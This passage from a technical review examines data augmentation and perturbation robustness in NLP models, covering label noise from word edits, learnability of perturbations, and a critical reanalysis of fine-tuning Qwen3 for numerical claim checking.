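If altered copies make up a share $a$ of the training data, and a share $q$ of those copies has the wrong label, then the share of all labels that the edits make wrong is $e=a\times q$. For a dataset of 500 examples, Wei and Zou recommend 16 copies of each. That gives 8,000 copies among 8,500 texts, so $a$ is 94%. If 5% of the copies have the wrong label, that is 400 wrong labels, and $e$ is 4.7%. With one copy per original and the same $q$, $e$ is 2.5%.

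A value of 5% for $q$ is realistic. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports a manual check of the first 500 copies from each of several methods. Dictionary synonyms changed the correct label of 4% to 5% of hateful posts and positive film reviews, but of at most 1% of harmless posts and negative reviews. Hateful posts presumably changed label more often because losing one word can make them harmless, while a random synonym seldom makes a harmless post hateful. Back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, changed the label of at most 2% in any category, and rewriting by GPT-3 changed almost none.

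The same researchers found that a BERT classifier did best with GPT-3's copies and worst with those from the method that changed the most labels, as one would expect if wrong labels hurt accuracy. However, the reported gain from GPT-3 is exactly 1.6 points on each of four very different datasets, which is odd enough to warrant some caution about the accuracy figures.

### What wrong labels do to confidence

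Suppose that texts of a certain kind are positive with probability $p$, and that a share $e$ of their labels is wrong at random. A training label then reads "positive" with probability

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p.$$

The usual training loss is smallest when the model's output matches the frequencies in its training labels, so the model learns this value instead of $p$. A confidence of 99% becomes 94% when $e$ is 4.7%, and 79% when $e$ is 20%. A probability of 50% doesn't change, and all other probabilities move towards 50%.

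Olmin and Lindsten (2021) proved in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that, for any number of categories, random label errors do not change the order of the categories as long as the right label remains more common than any particular wrong one. In theory, then, these errors make a model less confident without changing its answers.

In practice, the answers also change, but later. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a recent relative of BERT, to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a request. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones and tested the model on 1,065 messages with unchanged labels.

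| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points |

At 10%, accuracy barely changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Each noisy row comes from a single training run. Some of the lost confidence may also come from a final step that adjusts the model's probabilities, because the data for that step contained wrong labels as well.

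Label errors from word edits are probably worse than random ones because they resemble each other. Nearly every copy that has lost its only "not" is mislabeled in the same way, and among texts like "The film was funny" the wrong label could become the more common one. Khan and Misri tested a similar kind of error by always replacing a label with the wrong option that models most easily confuse with it. At an error rate of 20%, this lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random errors.

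Wrong labels also hurt performance more when data are scarce, which is when developers are most likely to use augmentation. With half the training data, random errors in 20% of the labels lowered performance by 5.6 points.

### Correct labels on unnatural text

An edited copy can have the right label and still be a poor training example. In one of Wei and Zou's examples, insertion produces a review of a comedy "played out on funniness the back roads of life". It is still praise, but no reviewer would write it. Training on such text teaches the model about inputs it will never receive, so it learns less about realistic ones.

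In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how much of the damage comes from wrong labels. They used EDA on RTE, a task in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim. In one copy, EDA removed the word "rabies" from a passage that was supposed to confirm a case of rabies. With only 32 original training examples, two pretrained models had the following accuracy.

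| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 61.40% | 81.95% |
| With EDA copies | 58.33% | 77.38% |
| With wrongly labelled copies replaced by originals | 59.39% | 80.75% |
| With wrong labels corrected | 61.07% | 83.39% |

Replacing the wrongly labelled copies recovered about three quarters of the performance DeBERTa had lost, but only a third of what ALBERT had lost. Unnatural text may account for the rest. The effects of wrong labels and unnatural text are not fully separated, because Zhou and colleagues labelled any copy too garbled to understand as "not supported", and they warn that the judgements are subjective.

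With corrected labels, DeBERTa did better than it had without augmentation. Zhou and colleagues also wrote copies by hand. On RTE, adding copies that preserved the label lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.1% to 67.6%, while adding copies that reversed the label, and were relabeled to match, raised accuracy to 76.1%. Evidently, a copy whose edit changes the answer can be a good training example if its label is changed too.

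*SoftEDA* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the work of correcting labels by making the labels of all altered copies less certain. With two categories and a softening of 0.2, a copy of a negative review gets the target "90% negative, 10% positive". The clearest test is CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because a random edit often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Ordinary EDA lowered BERT's accuracy on CoLA from 75.38% to 74.93%. All five degrees of softening tested gave at least 75.40%, and the best gave 76.88%. On the other six datasets, softening helped at some settings and hurt at others.

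### Little gain for pretrained classifiers

Wei and Zou tested EDA on older networks that started from random weights. It raised average accuracy across five datasets from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8% to 88.6% with all the data. They suspected that pretrained models would gain much less.

In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) confirmed this for BERT and two successors with more pretraining, XLNet and RoBERTa. "Task-agnostic" edits are made without regard to what the model has to decide. They tested EDA and back-translation through German on six datasets, covering sentiment, subjectivity, question types, similarity of meaning, and whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with Wei and Zou's two networks for comparison.

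| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All (about 4,000 to 9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| CNN, not pretrained | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

These figures are biased in favor of augmentation, because for the pretrained models they use the better of the two methods, which together had twice as many tuning runs as the baseline. Much of BERT's gain also came from one dataset, MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Longpre and colleagues suggested that models use the word "not" as a shortcut on this dataset, and that augmentation weakens the shortcut by spreading such cues more evenly across the labels.

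Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, tested twelve augmentation methods, including EDA, back-translation, several kinds of word substitution and automatic summaries. They fine-tuned BERT-large and a GPT-2 model of similar size on three datasets. Some models trained on the original texts and the altered copies together, while others trained on the copies first and the originals afterwards, so that training ended on real text. The table shows how many of the twelve methods beat training on originals alone by average F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

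| Share of the data used | GPT-2, together | BERT, together | GPT-2, copies first | BERT, copies first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all the data, almost every method lowered the score. When data were scarce, augmentation helped BERT, as the usual advice predicts, but every method lowered GPT-2's score when it trained on a tenth of the data and the copies together. EDA, for example, lowered it from 0.857 to 0.823. When GPT-2 trained on the copies first and then on the originals, EDA made almost no difference. This suggests that unnatural text was part of the problem, although finishing on correctly labelled originals could also undo some of the harm from wrong labels.

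Okimura and colleagues gave two reasons for the losses with more data. Some copies have wrong labels, and the model may already have learned from pretraining what the other copies could add. Longpre and colleagues offered some evidence for the second reason. The film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only after augmentation, but RoBERTa classified correctly without it, had unusual phrasing and many rare words. A hundred of them contained 206 words that occurred nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. Synonym edits and back-translation expose an LSTM to more words and sentence patterns, but most of these already appear in RoBERTa's pretraining text. If so, the edits add errors to RoBERTa's training data but little new information.

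The ordering of the three models fits this explanation, but the models also differ in their training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining. Both studies tested only on unaltered text, and augmentation that does not improve accuracy there could still make a model more robust to perturbations.

### Perturbations that are easy to detect

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested models on altered text. They asked why some perturbations hurt a model more than others, and whether the answer also predicts how much augmentation helps. They proposed "learnability" as the explanation, meaning how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation from a few examples, and measured it in three steps.

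1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its real one. Nothing in the texts now predicts the label.
2. Perturb a chosen share of the training texts labelled 1 and leave all the others alone. The perturbation is now the only useful clue.
3. Train the model on these labels. Then take test texts labelled 1 and measure its accuracy on them with the perturbation and without it. The difference is the learnability.

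If the model answers "1" for 90% of the perturbed test texts and for 40% of the same texts unperturbed, learnability is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with eight different shares of the texts labelled 1 perturbed, between 0.1% and 100%. At 100%, all models detected all perturbations almost perfectly, so the differences between them appear at low shares. To give low shares enough weight, they summarised each curve of learnability against share by the area under it, with the share on a logarithmic scale.

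The experiments used BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and TextRNN, a recurrent network without pretraining. The eight perturbations were keyboard typos, misplaced spaces, doubled punctuation, random capitals, shuffled words, chat abbreviations, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and digits in place of letters ("r3vi3w"). The datasets were IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews, and pairs of Quora questions that may or may not mean the same thing.

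On IMDB, replacing letters with digits was the easiest perturbation to detect on average, with an area of 2.07, and misplacing spaces was the hardest, with 1.36. Detectability also varied by model. The area for shuffled words was 1.77 with BERT but 0.59 with TextRNN.

Each pair of a model and a perturbation then gave one data point. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Learnability compared with | IMDB | Yelp | Quora |
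|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when a model meets the perturbation untrained | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Gain in perturbed accuracy from training on the same perturbation | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The first row means that perturbations that are easier to detect do more harm to a model that has not trained on them. This is not obvious, because learnability describes a model that has trained on the perturbation, while the harm is to one that has not. The second row means that training on a perturbation helps more when the perturbation is easy to detect.

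That second result covers only perturbation types the models saw in training. No model was trained on typos and then tested on shuffled words, for example, so the correlations don't show whether robustness transfers between types. The experiments also did not measure how the augmentation affected clean accuracy.

Part of the second correlation may reflect how much there was to regain, since augmentation can hardly recover ten points when the perturbation removed only two. Zhang and colleagues argued that this is not the full explanation, because learnability could drive both the harm from a perturbation and the gain from augmentation. But they did not separate the two explanations, and they say they have not shown a causal relationship.

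Learnability may be connected to failed transfer. A model that easily recognises digits in place of letters could learn a response that works only on that perturbation. This remains a guess until someone tests such models on other perturbations.

### Which kinds of variation BERT can learn

Training on text perturbed in the same way as the test text does not always work well either. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) rewrote Wikipedia sentences by nine rules and fine-tuned BERT to fill in a missing word in the rewritten text. They then tested it on 931 new sentences rewritten by the same rule as the training sentences. The table gives the percentage of missing tokens that BERT filled in correctly for six of the rules, by number of training sentences.

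| Rule | Example | None | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each letter with the next in the alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Exchange similar consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Drop grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Use a more specific word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
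| Use the opposite word | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

For comparison, BERT filled in 58.8% on ordinary text before any fine-tuning and 47.7% after fine-tuning on the largest set of ordinary sentences.

Performance on the spelling changes soon reached a plateau. Increasing the training data from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences added less than one point for shifted letters and 3.5 points for exchanged consonants. The last three rules needed much more data, but the same increase added between 10 and 21 points. Srivastava and Chiang attributed this difference to how BERT splits text into tokens. To handle opposites, BERT has to learn new uses for words it already knows, whereas it receives "poodz" as the unfamiliar sequence "p", "ood", "z".

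Unlike BERT, Belinkov and Bisk's translation model took letters as input, and it recovered nearly all of its accuracy on misspellings it had trained on. This fits the explanation, but Belinkov and Bisk trained their whole model from scratch, while Srivastava and Chiang adjusted only BERT's attention layers and left the token vectors fixed, which may have made new spellings particularly hard to learn. Srivastava and Chiang's results also come from single runs.

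Mixing ordinary sentences into the training data, so that only half the sentences were rewritten, lowered accuracy on rewritten text by about four points on average.

### Larger models

Most of these classifiers have fewer than 400 million parameters and are now mainly of historical interest, but the doubts about generic word edits also apply at a somewhat larger scale. Zhou and colleagues tested seven existing augmentation methods on a DeBERTa model with over a billion parameters, again using 32 examples per task. Most of the methods brought marginal gains at best, and in some cases accuracy fell sharply.

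Larger models can still be sensitive to spelling, depending on the model and task. Srivastava and Chiang cite a 2024 study in which Llama 3 and 3.1 performed poorly on text with altered letters, but in Peters and Martins's tests, swapping letters only slightly reduced GPT-3.5's translation quality. Training on noise can still help such models handle noisy text, as it did for Tao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model. These results don't establish what happens in models that write code or follow open-ended instructions.

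Large models now also write the altered copies. GPT-3's rewrites matched their original labels far more reliably than copies made with dictionary synonyms did. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) points out that, in tasks where every word needs its own label, mismatches become a risk again when the model has to supply the labels too.

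## Numerical claim checking with one perturbation type left out

Most of the experiments so far tested only some combinations of training and test perturbations. Aarnes and Setty tested nearly all of them for one task, checking claims that contain numbers, and concluded that the gains carry over to perturbation types the model has not seen. Their scores support this for some types, but for others much of the apparent transfer comes from the model's tendency to answer "false".

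### Six ways to alter a number

The claims come from *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which collected 15,514 claims about quantities and dates from 45 fact-checking organisations and gathered evidence for them from the web. One claim is that American families earning $86,000 would pay $794 more tax on average under a Republican plan. The evidence contains the same figure but applies it to only 8 million households, so the claim is false. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful statements, and 58% of the claims are false, 19% true and the rest mixed. Aarnes and Setty dropped the mixed claims.

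Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, had already defined the six perturbation types and tried them on models without any fine-tuning.

| Type | Original | Altered, still true | Altered, now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rewriting | 3.5% | three point five percent | thirty-five percent |
| Approximation | 50 years | about 50 years | about 5 years |
| Range | 30 million | 25–35 million | 10–15 million |
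| Masking | 3.5% | – | #### |
| Random replacement | 12 points | – | 47 points |
| Minus sign | 5% | – | −5% |

The two main test directions both start with true claims. Claims "made false" became false when the alteration changed their value, while claims "kept true" stayed true. Aarnes and Setty did not try to make false claims true, because a claim can be false for reasons unrelated to its number, as the tax claim is.

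Calling a masked claim false is a convention, since a sentence with its number blanked out is arguably neither true nor false. In the 2025 tests, models without worked examples in the prompt often treated the "#" signs as a placeholder, filled in the number from the evidence and answered "true". None of them gave more than 26% of masked claims the "false" label that Aarnes and Setty wanted. Many also dismissed the minus sign as a typo.

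For the 2026 experiments, Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using QLoRA. This method keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains small matrices added to them. The model reads a claim and an evidence passage, typically about 500 words long, and returns a verdict. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. Their main results come from versions with weights rounded to 4 bits, but they also tested most models at 16 bits.

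### Training on one type at a time

Fine-tuning on unaltered claims alone made the model far worse at spotting wrong numbers. Before fine-tuning, it rejected about 85% of the claims made false by approximation, 82% of those made false by a range and 70% of those with a wrong number written in words. Afterwards, it rejected only 5% to 13% of the claims made false by each type of change. Its accuracy on unaltered true claims rose from 86.35% to 95.83%, so a test on unaltered text would have shown an improvement.

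Aarnes and Setty argue that the model learned to confirm claims that resemble the evidence on the surface because it never saw a plausible claim whose number contradicts the evidence. The tax claim shows how this could happen. Its figure is correct, so checking the figure would not have helped the model label it.

The model may also have learned to judge claims by their wording. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) found that classifiers do this on FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa model given only the claims gave the right verdict for 79.09% of FEVER's true and false claims, compared with 92.24% when it also had the evidence. According to the same paper, this bias is less serious in claims that people made in real life. Still, a model that judges claims by topic or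 phrasing would also overlook an altered number, and the scores fit both explanations.

Models trained on a single perturbation type did well on that type but much worse on others. In the 4-bit results, a model trained only on number rewriting scored 97.22% on claims made false by number rewriting and 21.76% on masked claims. The table shows the 16-bit results for claims made false, as percentages.

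| Training data | Approximation | Number rewriting | Range | Minus sign | Masking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 8.6 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Approximation | 96.4 | 36.1 | 85.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 92.1 |
| Number rewriting | 92.8 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 13.5 | 28.2 | 95.8 |
| Range | 72.7 | 42.1 | 97.4 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 78.7 |
| Minus sign | 54.7 | 36.6 | 50.5 | 98.1 | 19.9 | 69.0 |
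| Masking | 29.0 | 23.4 | 33.2 | 27.1 | 99.5 | 42.1 |
| Random | 97.6 | 74.9 | 94.6 | 38.8 | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| All six | 97.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Every single-type model did better on every unseen type than the model trained only on originals, so if transfer means a gain over that model, it occurred in all thirty cells. But that model's scores in the top row are so low that almost any training that makes a model more likely to answer "false" would produce gains.

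Part of the gain on false claims came from rejecting most claims, including true ones. The model trained on random replacement rejected 94.6% of the ranges that excluded the true value but accepted only 23.6% of those that included it. For the model trained on number rewriting, the figures were 96.8% and 27.4%. The two models therefore averaged about 59% and 62% across both kinds of range, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

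Transfer between approximations and ranges looks more genuine. The model trained on ranges rejected 72.7% of the wrong approximations and accepted 92.8% of the acceptable ones, an average of 83%, compared with 52% for the model trained only on originals. The model trained on approximations averaged 80% on ranges. Training on either type teaches the model that an inexact figure can still be right, so this is transfer between similar perturbations.

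### Leaving one type out

Each leave-one-out model was trained on the original claims and five of the six perturbation types. For the three types with a version that keeps the claim true, these are the 4-bit results when that type was left out of training.

| Omitted type | Made false | Kept true | Average | Average of untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 97.8% | 54.0% | 75.9% | 82.8% |
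| Range | 95.3% | 65.8% | 80.5% | 83.8% |
| Number rewriting | 62.0% | 93.1% | 77.6% | 78.5% |

The averages are simple means of the two directions, calculated from tables in Aarnes and Setty's paper, which does not report them. On the same measure, the model trained only on originals scores about 52% for each type, and the model trained on all six types scores 92% to 94%.

Whether this counts as transfer depends on the comparison. Training on the other five types recovered roughly 60% to 70% of the performance gap between clean-only and all-type training. But the model still did no better than it had before any fine-tuning, so the other five types largely undid the damage caused by fine-tuning on original claims.

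The untuned model's averages are somewhat inflated because they exclude answers that Aarnes and Setty's program could not read as a verdict. These made up 17.9% of its answers on claims that the perturbation made false and 10.3% on claims it left true. If unreadable answers counted as errors and were equally common for every perturbation type, the untuned averages would drop to roughly 71% for approximation, 72% for ranges and 68% for number rewriting, and all three leave-one-out models would score higher than the untuned model. Some of that lead would come from learning the answer format, though, which is unrelated to unseen perturbations.

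Each score also comes from a single training run and is measured on only about 140 to 220 test claims. Chance could easily produce the 0.9-point gap for number rewriting, and it may also explain the 3.3-point gap for ranges. The model trained without ranges accepted 65.8% of the correct ranges at 4 bits but only 52.1% at 16 bits, although Aarnes and Setty describe the 16-bit results as differing from the 4-bit ones by at most a few points. If rounding the weights differently can move a score by almost 14 points, a second training run might well move it as much.

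At 16 bits, the leave-one-out averages were 77% for approximation, 74% for ranges and 78% for number rewriting. The untuned model scored 88%, 88% and 67%, so leave-one-out training was now clearly ahead on number rewriting but further behind on the other two. However, the untuned model is a poor baseline at this precision because it gave no readable verdict in 40% to 56% of cases.

The other three types have no version that keeps the claim true, so they can be tested in only one direction. The model trained without masked claims reached 13.43% accuracy on them. Aarnes and Setty write that this is worse than the untuned model, but their table lists 8.87% for the untuned model, so accuracy rose slightly. The result is still a failure in practice, since training on masked claims brings accuracy to 100%. The failure is easy to understand if rejecting masked claims is a convention, because a model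 couldn't learn that convention from the other five types.

When the minus-sign perturbation was left out of training, the model's accuracy on it was 67.3%. Aarnes and Setty count this as a collapse because it is 24 points below the same model's accuracy on unaltered true claims. But it is a large gain over training only on clean claims. At 16-bit precision, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 65.4%, although this test has only about fifty claims.

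Random replacement gives the strongest evidence of transfer. At 16 bits, a model that had not trained on it rejected 95.8% of the claims with random numbers, compared with 15.3% after clean-only training and 71.4% for the untuned model. The same model accepted 94.1% of the altered claims that were still true, so it was not answering "false" to everything. But it had already seen wrong numbers in digits during training, because wrong approximations and wrong ranges contain them.

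### When an alteration comes to mean "false"

Aarnes and Setty call approximation redundant as a training type because a model trained without approximations still rejected 97.84% of the wrong ones. But the same model also rejected 46% of the true ones, so "redundant" is an odd word for this training type. Aarnes and Setty report this drop in accuracy and attribute it to the model no longer recognising that a claim with "about" in it can still be true.

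A likely cause is that the models learned to treat an altered number as a sign that the claim is false. Of the 22,180 altered claims that Aarnes and Setty generated for training, only 2,245 (10%) are true, compared with 28% of the originals. They controlled the mix when they drew the training sets, so the models may have seen a different share of true claims. But claims with masked numbers, random numbers or added minus signs are always labelled false, whatever the mix.

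For the other three types, the training data contain offsetting examples. Among the approximations made from true claims, 539 stay true and 539 become false, so the word "about" does not indicate whether a claim is true, and the model has to use the value. Leaving out approximation removes these examples, and the model then relies on what it has learned about altered numbers in general. In terms of the two-feature example, training on alterations that flip the label moves weight toward the number but does not ensure that the model reads it correctly.

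The shortcut cannot explain all the results, because errors on unseen number rewriting and masking tend to be wrong acceptances. Without number rewriting in training, the model accepted 38% of the claims with wrong numbers in words, and without masking it accepted 87% of the masked ones. A narrower rule, that a claim is false if its digits do not appear in the evidence, fits more of the results. This rule would wrongly reject many correct ranges, which seldom state the exact figure from the evidence, and many correctly rounded numbers, because rounding often changes the digits. It would not reject written-out or masked numbers, which have no digits to compare.

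The model trained only on random replacement behaved roughly as this rule predicts. At 4 bits, it accepted 94.9% of the correct numbers written as words, 58.3% of the correct approximations and 18.4% of the correct ranges. It also rejected 59.3% of the masked claims at 16 bits, which the rule doesn't explain. The digit rule is a guess based on the pattern of scores, and Aarnes and Setty say they have no explanation for what happens inside the models.

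The leave-one-out model, which trained on random replacement and four other types, rejected only 16.2% of masked claims at 16 bits, well below that 59.3%. More varied training made the result on masking worse, probably because the other types include altered claims that are true, which taught the model not to reject every strange-looking number. The apparent transfer from random replacement to masking was probably a general tendency to reject unfamiliar numbers, which the more varied training removed.

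Prompting can produce the same bias without any training. In the 2025 study, Aarnes and Setty added one altered, false claim of each perturbation type to the prompt. Qwen3-32B then rejected 67.6% of masked claims, up from 16.4%. But it accepted 44.4% of correct ranges, down from 62.2%, and its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell by five percentage points.

The opposite bias appears when training contains only changes that preserve the label. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words in the training text with synonyms. They then attacked the model with two kinds of word swap.

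| Training | Synonym swaps that wrongly changed the answer | Antonym swaps that wrongly left it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With both, in opposite directions | 25.7% | 34.3% |

In the third row, training pulled the model's internal representation of a sentence towards those of its synonym copies and pushed it away from those of its antonym copies. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was about 84% for all three models. As with the numbers, testing in only one direction would have been misleading, because the second model looks the most robust of the three when judged on synonyms alone.

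### Near misses

Aarnes and Setty anticipated the objection that their models merely detect altered claims. They grouped the altered claims by how far the new value was from the old one, and compared the untuned model with the one trained on all six perturbation types.

| Change in value | Untuned | All six types | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.17% | 96.07% | 5.90 | 60% |
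| Up to 10% | 87.99% | 95.49% | 7.50 | 62% |
| 10% to 25% | 90.11% | 98.55% | 8.44 | 85% |
| 25% to 50% | 94.14% | 99.39% | 5.26 | 90% |
| 50% to 100% | 94.06% | 98.83% | 4.77 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.69% | 99.60% | 2.91 | 88% |

The gain is largest for changes of up to 25%. They argue that a model that detects traces of editing would improve equally for changes of every size, or most where the edit is most obvious.

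This argument doesn't account for where the untuned model made its mistakes. Most claims with a clearly changed value are false, so a model that answered "false" to every altered claim would score close to 100% in the lower rows. That model would also gain the most on the smaller changes, where the untuned model was weakest. Fine-tuning removed a smaller share of the errors for changes of up to 10% than for larger ones (last column, calculated from the other figures).

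The claims that stayed true after perturbation are better evidence against the shortcut. The model trained on all six types accepted 91.4% of them, which it could not have done by rejecting whatever looked altered. So this model does seem to compare values, at least for the perturbations in its training data. The near-miss analysis doesn't show whether the skill extends to unseen types, because this model had trained on every type. Aarnes and Setty did not repeat the analysis for the leave-one-out models.

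### Accuracy on unaltered claims

Training on altered numbers slightly reduced performance on clean text. The model trained on all six types accepted 93.2% of unaltered true claims, compared with 95.8% after clean-only training. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted only 84.9%.

To find the cause, Aarnes and Setty trained another model on the six perturbation types without any original claims. Its accuracy on true claims rose again. They concluded that the original claims, not the altered ones, had shifted the model's decisions, but the results on false claims complicate this conclusion.

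| Training data | Unaltered true claims | Unaltered false claims | All unaltered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Originals and all six types | 93.2% | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| All six types, no originals | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.2% |

The percentages imply a test set of 264 true and 615 false claims, and the last column is calculated from those counts. Without the originals in training, the model classified four more true claims correctly but twelve fewer false ones, so overall clean accuracy fell. Training on the originals seems to have made the model more likely to answer "false" to an ordinary claim, perhaps because 72% of the originals are false.

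Training without the originals raised accuracy on altered claims, from 91.4% to 94.5% on claims kept true and from 98.4% to 99.0% on claims made false (the latter compared at 16 bits). Part of the loss on true claims therefore comes from mixing in originals, as Aarnes and Setty say, but the numbers involved are tiny and the model trained without originals is slightly worse on ordinary text.

### From English to Spanish

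The fine-tuned models kept much of their robustness in Spanish, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. Aarnes and Setty altered 2,633 Spanish claims in five of the six ways, all but masking, and tested three models on them without further training.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 96.44% for the untuned model to 97.36% for the model trained on all six perturbation types, because about 91% of the test cases came from claims that were false to begin with. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 73.7% to 97.1% on true claims that the perturbation made false, without lowering it on those that stayed true (79.0% before and 79.6% after).

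The size of the gain is hard to measure because the untuned model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims that were altered to be false. If the rest count as errors, its score is 18%. The change of language is also easier to handle here than it may seem, since digits look the same in Spanish and Qwen3 already knew the language.

The third model was trained without approximations, so the Spanish approximations were new to it in both language and type. It rejected 98.8% of the wrong ones and accepted 64.6% of the correct ones, the same imbalance as in English. Its average of 82% was lower than the 88% of the model trained on all six types and higher than the untuned model's 76%, although that last figure is based on fewer than a hundred readable answers.

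On AVeriTeC, a second set of English claims, fine-tuning did not improve accuracy. Where both models gave a verdict, the fine-tuned model was about one point less accurate, which could easily be chance. But it always gave a readable answer, while the untuned model failed to in 37.5% of cases.

### When the evidence changes instead

All six types change the claim and leave the evidence alone. Aarnes and Setty also tested changes to the evidence with the claim held fixed, using the VitaminC dataset from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021). The dataset pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. One claim is that Toyota's Prius cars sold more than 5 million units and made up less than 65.5% of the company's sales. The older sentence gives 4.7 million and 66.8%, which makes the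 claim false, and the newer one gives 5.264 million and 65.4%, which makes it true.

The rule "altered means false" and cues in the wording don't help here, because the claim is unaltered and is true in one case and false in the other. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* had proposed test pairs with this property, so that guessing from the claim alone does no better than chance.

Aarnes and Setty selected the cases where the edit changed a number. Their test set has 11,887 combinations of claim and evidence, including 5,227 pairs like the Prius one. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies the claim correctly with both sentences. The last column gives accuracy on the altered-number claims from the earlier experiments.

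| Training data | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pairs correct | Altered-claim test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | – |
| Originals and six types of altered claim | 78.35% | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 98.20% |

Fine-tuning on altered claims made the model much worse at handling altered evidence than it was before fine-tuning. The true loss may be even larger, because the untuned model's unreadable answers are counted as errors.

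Most of the new errors were wrong confirmations. In 31.5% of pairs, up from 8.4%, the fine-tuned model accepted a claim that the evidence refuted. For example, it took "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty concluded that the model checks whether two quantities are roughly equal, not whether the inequality holds.

Checking whether two numbers are roughly equal works well on the six perturbation types, where correct approximations stay close to the original value and wrong ones do not. It works badly on VitaminC because Schuster and colleagues asked annotators to avoid copying exact values, which led to many claims with "more than" or "less than". The near-perfect scores on altered claims did not reveal this weakness.

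Other differences may have contributed. VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence, typically 26 words long, while the fine-tuned model had trained on passages about twenty times as long. The untuned model also writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned model gives only a verdict, even when prompted to reason step by step. A prompt that explained how to treat "more than" and "less than" raised the fine-tuned model's score on pairs from 54.45% to 69.16%, closing about half the gap with the untuned model.

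Training on VitaminC fixed the problem but created the reverse one, with accuracy on the altered-claim test falling to 80.86%. A model trained on both kinds of data did well on both tests, slightly beating the specialist models trained on only one kind. In Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, by contrast, a model trained on a mixture of misspellings did several points worse on each kind than a specialist did. The joint model's small lead here may come from the quantity of data, since it had 34,567 training examples, about twice as many as either specialist, and Aarnes and Setty did not train a specialist on that many.

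## Code generation from perturbed instructions

A model that writes programs can't score well just by favouring one of two answers, as a fact-checking model can on some benchmarks, because each program has to pass tests. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, by a team at Polytechnique Montréal, reports that training on altered instructions makes such models more robust but slightly reduces their accuracy on unaltered instructions. This is true by the team's main measure, but the number of tasks solved from altered instructions hardly changed on average.

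### Nine ways to alter an instruction

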